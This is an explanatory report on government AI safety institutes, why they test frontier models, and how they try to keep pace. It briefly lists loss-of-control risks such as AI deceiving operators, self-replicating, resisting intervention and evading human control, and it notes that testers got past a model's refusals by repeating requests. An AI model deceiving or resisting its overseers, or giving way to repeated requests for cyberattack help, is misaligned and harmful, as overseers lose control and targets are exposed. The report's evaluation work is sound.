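# Why AI safety institutes concentrate on frontier models, and how they try to keep up with fast-changing capabilities

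## What AI safety institutes are and what "frontier" means

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same month, and nine countries and the European Union now coordinate this work through an international network. Most institutes cannot regulate. Their researchers test AI models, in some cases before public release, and report the results to ministers, other governments and the companies that built the models. Some institutes have since changed their names, but "AI safety institute" remains the usual term.

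### From a taskforce to a network

The British institute grew out of a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are examples. By September the government had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). In November it became a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

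The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the institute's purpose. The Taskforce it replaced had also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the institute, and only the safety research and testing moved to the new body. The institute therefore began with a narrower brief, although ministers hoped that safer AI would speed up adoption.

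The launch coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, does not list China as a participant.

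Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese bodies a "first wave" because all three focused on technical work, dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. Other governments adapted the model. The European Union's AI Office tests general-purpose models much as an institute would, but it also regulates the AI market. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and France put more weight on innovation. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The agency's website now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

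In November 2024 ten of these bodies met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a matter of keeping pace with the technology. The network develops shared testing methods but has no authority over its members or over companies. Its members completed their first joint guidance around a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),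 covers how to decide what a test is for, make results from different testers comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep usable records of a test run.

### What the British institute may and may not do

In the founding paper, the UK government gave the institute one mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This mission is about knowledge, so an institute could fulfil it completely even if a harmful model were released, as long as it had warned the people who could have acted.

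The mission leads to three functions, the first of which is evaluation. Ministers listed four areas for the early tests: abilities that could help someone do harm, such as knowledge of weapons or hacking; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of developers' built-in protections; and signs that people could lose control of a system. They gave two reasons for testing inside government: companies were mostly testing their own products and outsiders could not check the results, and some tests need secret knowledge about weapons and national security that only a state holds.

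The institute's second function is research, because ministers expected evaluations to have limits, perhaps fundamental ones. One problem they asked the institute to work on is that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do. The paper also directs the institute towards questions that companies and universities neglect, including how to build safer systems.

The third function is information exchange. Competition law and trade secrets restrict what rival developers can tell each other, and in 2023 they also had no clear way to share information with the government. The institute was meant to be a trusted go-between, on a voluntary basis, and to pass its own findings to regulators, foreign partners and, where it could do so safely, the public. For example, in November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than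 people's ability to oversee them, though it said it was highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The institute is not a regulator, and it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model. It also does not declare any system "safe", because clean test results cannot guarantee safety. When a model completes a dangerous task, testers learn that it can, but when it fails, they learn only that it failed under those conditions, with those instructions and in the time they allowed. A better-equipped attacker might succeed with the same model a week later.

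The institute also has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Giving it that power would take legislation.

### A frontier that moves

AI safety institutes first test the models that count as "frontier". The governments that signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as certain narrow systems. They singled out these models because the models' abilities were poorly understood and hard to predict.

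The definition compares each model with the best of its day and doesn't specify a test score, an amount of computing power or a list of products. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because a competitor releases a better one. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how quickly this happens on cyber tasks. It found that the recent downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

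A model that has fallen behind the frontier can still do everything that worried testers when it was new, and by then many more people may have something equivalent. For this or similar reasons, some researchers prefer a definition based on danger. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, adopts one from Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which defines frontier systems as highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This definition and the Bletchley one cover mostly the same models at release. Once a model is overtaken, it no longer meets the Bletchley definition but still meets Anderljung's for as long as it could do serious harm. The drawback of Anderljung's definition is that someone has to decide how dangerous is dangerous enough before the tests that would settle it.

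The Bletchley wording does not specify how close a model must come to the leading ones, or in which skills. A model might lead in programming and trail in biology, and whether it counts as frontier would then depend on what the tester is worried about. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing from the days before Bletchley, said that work was still under way to identify where the frontier lay. In the founding paper, the government called the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" contested, offered "the cutting edge" as a working definition, and promised to look for a clearer one.

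The term also covers some narrow systems, which do one task or a small set of related tasks. The founding paper includes a narrow system in the institute's scope if it has "high potential for harm". A model built solely to design proteins might qualify, for example. The summit briefing explains that nobody could know in 2023 whether the riskiest future systems would be general or narrow, and that a general model might use narrow ones as tools. In practice, "frontier" works more as a rule for setting priorities than as a precise category. The rule is to look first at the most capable general models and at any specialised system that could do unusual damage.

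### The basic terms of testing

An **evaluation** is a systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work, without a pass mark. For Zero Energy, one of the British institute's cyber tests, staff built a simulated computer network for an invented company that held sensitive commercial research, and set AI models to attack it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack, and the second took just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

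The test network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the models would get through a well-guarded company. But the institute described its findings as a lower bound, because the models behaved in ways its staff had not seen before and could probably do more than the test showed.

**Safeguards** are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The Zero Energy models ran without the usual safeguards. Testers who want to know a model's underlying ability need to test it this way, since they learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done. They test the strength of the safeguards separately by attacking them, with automated methods or by hand, to see what gets through.

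**Pre-deployment testing** is evaluation before the developer releases a model. Its findings are useful largely because the developer can still strengthen a filter, restrict who gets access or postpone the release. However, the tester depends on the developer, who alone has the model at that point. Nobody can observe how a model affects its users' beliefs or privacy until it has users, so the founding paper also allows for tests after release that draw on usage data and incident reports.

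What an institute can achieve after a model is released depends heavily on how the developer releases it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send in requests, so it can correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download. People can run it on their own machines, study it and adapt it, which is very useful to researchers and small firms. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A warning issued after an open-weight release can still help defenders prepare.

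### What agility would mean

The British AI Security Institute describes itself as "a startup in the government" with the agility of the private sector. That claim is hard to check. A more useful measure is the time it takes to get from a new capability in a model to a reliable finding about it, and from that finding to a response by someone able to act. The finding must be reliable because an institute could otherwise score well by rushing its work.

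Fort notes that the older international bodies that set industrial standards typically revise a standard every five years, which is longer than any AI safety institute has existed. An institute that kept to that schedule would be describing models that nobody uses any more.

The institute took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. If staff had started work only when the new ability appeared, their finding would have come about five months later. They had it quickly because the test was ready, so speed at this stage depends largely on guessing correctly, months ahead, what models will soon be able to do. The institute had mixed success at this. The Jakarta Post reported that the pace of progress had caught it off guard, which it exists to prevent. And when a model solves a test at once, the result shows that its ability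 has passed a certain point but not by how much.

An institute has little control over how quickly others respond to its findings. A developer that accepts a finding before release can act on it without waiting for a new law, but governments move more slowly. After receiving the institute's letter, Burnham said he would seek an agreement on AI among the G20 countries, whose leaders meet under British chairmanship in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. If downloadable models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, then by about the middle of 2027, some months before the G20 leaders meet, anyone will be able to download a model that matches the best closed models of late 2026 on those tasks.

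## Why concentrate on the most advanced models

Five arguments support testing frontier models first. New abilities are hard to predict and tend to appear at the frontier. They then spread, so testing frontier models gives warning of abilities that many people will soon have. Governments have secret knowledge, and some independence from the industry, that developers and universities lack. An institute cannot test every model, so it should test those where a surprise would do the most harm. Finally, regulators in sectors such as medicine and finance already deal with ordinary uses of AI. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection can defeat one without weakening the others.

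### Where new abilities appear

The argument from unpredictability depends on two premises: that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that new abilities appear first in the most capable general models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a new model's skills can be hard to predict. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. Particular skills can appear much more abruptly, as researchers have seen with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A developer may therefore forecast the average error of its next model quite well and still not know whether that model will be able to break into a computer network.

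Other researchers doubt that the jumps are real, since a test that gives credit only for perfect answers can make steady progress look sudden. The case for testing does not depend on who is right. It needs only the weaker claim that progress regularly surprises informed people, which has good support. Anderljung and colleagues cite forecasters who expected slower progress on standard tests than actually occurred. More recently, two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK institute had seen since it began testing. The institute, which shortens its name to AISI, reported this in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

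Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) offer a simple model for the second premise in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In it, a system's performance depends on how many operations a developer's spending on training compute buys, and how much performance those operations yield. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same spending yields higher performance each year. If an ability, harmful or harmless, appears once performance passes a threshold, the developer with the largest budget reaches it first, a mid-sized company later, and an individual last.

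The model assumes that computing power largely determines performance and that all developers share the improvements. In practice, the largest developers keep some of their methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others, both of which lengthen their lead.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models are an exception to this pattern. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. A program of similar size that predicted how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone design a weapon, and its developer would need far less than a frontier budget. In one actual case, researchers used a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

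*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the think tank BISI, summarizes the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. It reports that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore has high potential for misuse and is open to anyone. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

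Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI. Someone who builds a program to find poisons intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so lawmakers can write a targeted rule. That approach is reasonable for legislation, but it does not help an institute that wants early notice of biological risk, because a rule against building such tools does not reveal which ones exist. For biology, then, the objection refutes the premise that danger appears first at the frontier, and an institute has to look for specialised tools separately, as the UK institute's scope allows. The premise holds up better for hacking and manipulation, since those tasks draw on many skills at once, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to emerge first in the strongest general models.

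An older model can also acquire new abilities after release. Users discovered, for instance, that a language model solves more problems if they tell it to reason step by step, and developers have since connected models to search engines and other software. An institute that tests only the newest models will miss abilities that appear this way. It would discover the mistake when an incident involved a model that it had tested long before and not retested, or had never chosen to test.

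### How much warning the frontier gives

An ability spreads beyond the developer who first achieves it as the cost of reproducing it falls. In 2017, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given performance about every six and a half months. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present performance in about 22 months. This figure is only an illustration, because image recognition may be a poor guide to language models.

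Advanced capabilities can also spread by faster routes. Anderljung and colleagues collected several cases, without claiming that they were typical. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its model LLaMA, and other people posted them online within a week. About three months after ChatGPT's release, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 trying to recreate it by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. An independent group needed two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2.

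The range of four to seven months for cyber skills, which AISI published in July 2026, comes from two kinds of test. The institute's staff gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking a cipher or finding a flaw in a program. The best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

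A second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and did not lead in cyber skills even when it was new. The range therefore describes the best open model better than open models in general. The institute treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

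Defenders who can use a closed model have time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download an equivalent. If comparable open weights follow W months after the closed model's release, and an institute delivers its finding d months after that release, defenders have W − d months left. Each month of delay uses up 1/W of the warning time.

| Interval until comparable open weights | Warning time lost per month of delay | Warning left if the finding takes two months |
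|---|---|---|
| 10 months (upper end for most of 2025) | 10% | 8 months |
| 7 months (upper end in July 2026) | 14% | 5 months |
| 6 months (lower end for most of 2025) | 17% | 4 months |
| 4 months (lower end in July 2026) | 25% | 2 months |

The UK institute took five months to build its Zero Energy test. If it had started only when a new closed model came out, defenders would have had two months left of a seven-month interval, and a four-month interval would have ended before the test was ready. If an institute receives the model before release and finishes by release day, defenders have the whole interval.

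The calculation assumes that the next interval will resemble the last ones. AISI warned against relying on this assumption because its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within days. The British and American institutes tested it together, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. This result is consistent with an interval of four to seven months, which would put an open equivalent of the April models between August and November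 2026, but it is equally consistent with a longer interval.

A second assumption is that the warning time runs from the release of a closed model to the appearance of equivalent open weights. There is no warning time if attackers find a way around the closed model's safeguards on the first day, and a thief could take the weights even earlier. The measured interval may also be slightly too long, since the institute's staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

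The figure covers only cyber skills. Open models could take much more or much less time to catch up in biology or persuasion. These doubts don't defeat the argument that frontier tests give early warning, but they do make the length of that warning uncertain. An institute that quotes the figure should measure it again whenever a strong open model is released.

### Dangerous abilities and dangerous uses

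Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object that risk depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They developed the point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute.

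Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The attacker might use AI to scan social media, choose a target, write a personal message and exploit the stolen login. Most of these steps look innocent in isolation. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so training the model to refuse will either block useful work or fail to stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong "downstream", where attacks do their damage: email filters, secure browsers and operating systems, or checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

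The example shows that developers cannot make a model safe once and for all before they release it. But measuring what a model can do is different from making it safe. People who run email filters or hospital networks need to know what attackers will soon be able to try, and they cannot easily find out for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they list early warning systems and more technical expertise in government among the policies they think would help however AI develops. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they add that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

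They disagree with many supporters of frontier testing about what should happen next. They estimate that publicly available abilities lag the frontier by "at most a few months", close to the UK institute's own range for cyber skills, and infer that restricting releases can achieve little. In their view, governments would do better to spend the time and money on protecting schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. An institute can agree with all of this and still test frontier models, as long as its findings reach the people who run those services.

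The objection also limits what a test result can mean, because a new attacking skill may help defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have outperformed human experts for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The outcome could be different in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. An institute therefore has to report whether a model can find software flaws or design molecules, and also judge who gains from the ability. It has less evidence for that judgment, since its simulated networks contain no active defenders.

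*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply, argues that some protections make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The placement matters for open-weight models because anyone who runs a downloaded copy escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, and the refusals trained into the model may offer little resistance. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times until it complied. Defenders therefore have to rely on downstream protection, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, in the case where early warning matters most.

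### What a government can test that others cannot

Ministers said testing should happen inside government partly because some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, for example, a tester has to know which steps are missing from the published literature. The UK government therefore planned to involve defence and national security specialists in the institute's work. It also wanted evaluators who were free of commercial pressure.

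Governments have a strong reason to do the small part of the testing that depends on secret knowledge, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and some kinds of hacking. A university can examine how a chatbot treats job applicants just as well as a ministry can. The need for secret knowledge supports a focus on the frontier only because a model must supply what the published literature leaves out to give an attacker anything new, and the strongest general models are the most likely to do so. Specialised biological tools are again an exception.

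Independence from the industry would be just as valuable in testing ordinary systems as in testing frontier models. But a government body is less able to be impartial about ordinary systems, because the state is often the customer. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests and growing surveillance first among the dangers of AI. Arrests are made by the police, who are part of the state, so a government tester may be less independent of its own interior ministry than of OpenAI.

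Some critics doubt that institutes are independent of OpenAI and its rivals, and they object first to the word "frontier". They say it suggests explorers opening up new land, which flatters the companies that build the largest models and makes them seem the natural people to consult. In an opinion piece published after the Bletchley summit, AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, called the "frontier model" agenda faulty and dangerous. It compared the summit to "safety washing", a display of concern that leaves the business unchanged.

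The history of the term gives this complaint some support. Nerlich (2023) searched Scopus, a large database of academic articles, for "frontier AI" shortly before the summit and got nine results, the earliest of which was a 2019 article about medicine. Researchers had rarely used the phrase, then, when governments took it up. Company employees also helped to define it. Eight of the 24 people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed obligations for these companies, including possible licences, but a licensing requirement can also keep smaller rivals out of the market.

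*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* defends the term "frontier" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that governance should not cover those models alone. This seems right. A model's ability to break into a network does not depend on what the model is called, so the objection to the term does not affect the evidence about abilities. It does weaken the institutes' claim to independence, because companies that supply the models, the vocabulary and much of the expertise can influence which dangers an institute thinks of testing for, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

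An outsider can look for findings that developers would rather not see published. The UK institute's study of open-weight models included one that was unfavorable to sellers of closed models: on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. But the institute also warned that releasing open weights creates a lasting risk of misuse, a conclusion that suits closed developers.

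### Where a surprise would cost most

Even a well-funded institute can test only a fraction of the models that developers release, and Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a single general model for everything it might be able to do. The usual advice is to prioritize the models whose unexpected capabilities could do the most harm.

Safety institutes concentrate on frontier models because testing them is more likely to produce useful information. A test is worth little if everyone already knows the answer, or if nobody would act differently on learning it. Face recognition, for example, has already led the police to arrest innocent people. Further tests might refine the error rates, but the victims mostly need enforcement. By contrast, nobody knows exactly what a new frontier model can do, a mistake could do great harm, and the developer can still change its plans.

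*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI advances quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin's summary of the report singles this out as one of the basic difficulties for policymakers. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, and 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Frontier testing produces some evidence while early action is still possible, though it cannot remove the dilemma.

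An article in Scientific American rejects this order of priorities. It argues that the real threat is the harm AI already causes, including defamation, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and that talk of human extinction is hype that distracts from it. These harms come largely from ordinary systems, some of them technically unimpressive. Supporters of frontier work do not deny this. Anderljung and colleagues write that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and they present frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy.

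The appeal to present harms has much more force against a government's spending as a whole than against one specialised body's choice of tests. It only limits the argument for that choice, because a laboratory that is good at finding unknown abilities adds little where the facts are known. The UK government put an initial £100 million into the institute's predecessor and promised, subject to review, to continue the 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade. The argument from the value of information does not show that this money does more good than the same sum spent on enforcing housing or equality law. The UK institute also narrowed its focus over time. Its early plans covered effects on society, but it later dropped bias from its agenda.

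Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow and widespread harms, such as job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and growing inequality, to matter more than catastrophes if AI develops like earlier technologies. They add that testers cannot find these harms by examining a single model, because the harms arise from the way many organisations use many systems. An institute could therefore fulfil its mission of preventing surprise from new abilities without learning anything about these harms.

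The second difficulty is the ranking itself. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can calculate which policy has the best expected result. If they are right, and it is hard to see where the missing data would come from, no institute can claim to have worked out where a surprise would do the most harm. It can only make a judgement, which it should publish with its reasons so that others can dispute it. Some frontier testing is still justified, because early warning is useful under many different views of the future, and a government can see that without exact probabilities.

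The two authors also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to treating such risks as a separate and less urgent class. Whoever is right about priorities, if research can reduce the uncertainty, institutes with access to the most advanced systems have a reason to test them and are well placed to do so.

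Concentrating on the most advanced models might lead institutes to look for dangers in the wrong place. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. An unforeseen use of an old model's known abilities could surprise a government as badly as a new model could. Institutes should therefore spend part of their budgets studying attackers as well as models.

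### The division of labour with sector regulators

Existing rules already cover most ordinary uses of AI. Laws against lending discrimination, for example, apply to a bank whether an employee or a program made the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated, with or without AI. They also note that American state legislators introduced about 700 bills about AI in 2024, and that dozens passed. If other bodies cover these uses, an institute can concentrate on what nobody else covers.

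*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two kinds of safety work from an engineering standpoint. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety deals with properties that a model carries into every setting, such as the ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Under this division, a transport regulator works downstream and an AI safety institute works upstream.

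Suppose a hospital buys a program that runs on a frontier model and decides which patients a doctor should see first. An institute could test how easily someone can persuade the model to ignore its safeguards, but it could not determine whether the program is safe in that hospital, which depends on the patients, the staff and what happens when the program is wrong. The medical regulator has to find that out. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that developers cannot take responsibility for every setting because they cannot foresee them all.

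Sector rules also fail to cover some of the most dangerous users. Anderljung and colleagues point out that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do not belong to a regulated sector. A health regulator can set conditions for a hospital that uses a model, but it has no authority over someone who uses the same model to attack the hospital. This is the best reason to have a body that tests models upstream, and it holds even if every sector regulator does its job perfectly.

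The claim that regulators already *handle* ordinary uses is much weaker. Regulators can have authority over a problem and still fail to deal with it, and the discrimination and wrongful arrests that Scientific American lists occurred in areas the law already covers. Social media also gives reason for doubt. Investigators can often trace a car crash to a faulty product, but the harm from a recommendation algorithm is very hard to attribute, and Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators have been slow to act on it. The present-harms objection therefore defeats the argument as people usually make it.

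Sector regulators are the right bodies to oversee ordinary uses of AI because they know the setting and, unlike most AI safety institutes, can compel a company to act. But a government can rely on them only if they have enough staff and technical knowledge. The UK government foresaw part of this problem. It asked its AI safety institute to give other parts of government technical support and to keep them informed through the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the same department. If the arrangement works, an outsider should be able to identify decisions in which a regulator used the institute's findings.

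Sector regulators and frontier institutes may still both miss some harms. The government's founding paper already mentioned chatbots that encouraged people to do harmful things. A general chatbot answers questions about illness, debt and homework, so it belongs to no single sector. It may also run on a cheap model well behind the frontier, which a frontier institute has little reason to test.

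## Choosing which risks to study

No institute can study every harm that AI might cause, so each must decide which to leave to others. Britain's AI Security Institute set out its criteria in *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025. The institute asks whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI capabilities make it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to provide solutions.

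These criteria leave room for judgement. The institute presents them as some of "several factors", gives them no weights and does not state whether a risk has to meet all of them. It sets no threshold for "severe" or "widespread". Because the question about government concerns what it could do about a risk, a very serious risk could rank low if officials had nothing useful to offer. The choice also matters outside the institute. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reported that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, wanted the agenda to "galvanise other research bodies". Those bodies get less encouragement to study subjects that are missing from the list.

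### Cyberattacks and career advice

AI-assisted cyberattack rates highly on severity. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdowns were a precaution, so they show how many systems a single discovery can affect but not how much damage attackers would have done. AI-assisted cyberattack also rates highly on advanced capabilities, since the institute measured jumps in cyber skill in the closed models of April 2026.

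Government is best placed to understand the threat from cyberattacks, but it can remove only part of it. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on cybersecurity, which knows things about attackers that companies do not. The government can also repair its own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed. But private companies run most of the software that criminals attack, and they have to fix it themselves.

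The early evidence on cyberattacks was thin. Before the Bletchley summit, the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared language models with experts on each (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. This finding rested on the experts' judgement, since nobody had measured how novices did without a model. The AI Safety Institute put cyberattacks on its list largely because it expected progress similar to that in microbiology, where models' accuracy on 101 questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

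The institute's test for biased career advice had a more striking result. Its staff invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and changed only their sex or their parents' occupations. The language model played a friend recommending a career to each teenager. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The bias is plain, although this is one published example and no real teenager acted on the advice.

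Whether skewed advice from a chatbot counts as a severe risk depends on how one adds up small losses. A school leaver who becomes a historian instead of a diplomat may earn less, which is not a catastrophe, but a popular chatbot could give the same advice to every family of modest means. The institute's phrase "severe and widespread" suggests that many small harms are not enough. Someone who cared mainly about social mobility might reasonably disagree.

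Advanced capabilities do not seem to be the cause of bias either. The institute repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in image generators and found that newer models produced better images but were still biased. Bias fails this test on a strict reading, because progress has not made it worse, but passes on a looser one, because a more persuasive model that remembers its user for years could do more harm with the same bias.

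The case for a government tester is weakest here. A university could run the experiment, and developers would have to correct the fault. A government institute could add access before release, which would let it find the bias before anyone took the advice. Cyberattack ranks higher on all three criteria, but a minister with different priorities could apply the same criteria and keep both subjects.

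### Three lists in eighteen months

The British institute's list had changed twice by the time it published these criteria.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, acquiring weapons | Chemical and biological capabilities, cyberattack | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
| People and society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological effects, democracy | How AI affects the people who use it, and what they use it for | Societal resilience, human influence |
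| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-replication, resisting intervention | Self-replication, deception, building more capable AI | Autonomous systems |
| Safeguards | One of the four areas | Part of the testing scope | Moved to research on solutions |

The lists are not perfectly comparable because they had different purposes. In 2023 the government set priorities for early evaluations, in 2024 the institute described its pre-release testing, and in 2025 it published a research programme.

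The institute's founding list of risks was unusually broad. The UK government had focused on misuse and loss of control in its briefing for the Bletchley summit, and pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe and other forums for work on other harms. A few weeks later, it asked the new institute to study societal harms as well, and expected the list to grow.

The institute shortened its list instead. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, and it decided to test where it could add most value. It chose risks that were "both significant and plausible" and that it or a partner had the skills to study. It is sensible to start with those risks, but having the skills to study a risk doesn't show how dangerous it is. For example, an institute that hires mostly security specialists will keep finding that it is best equipped to study security.

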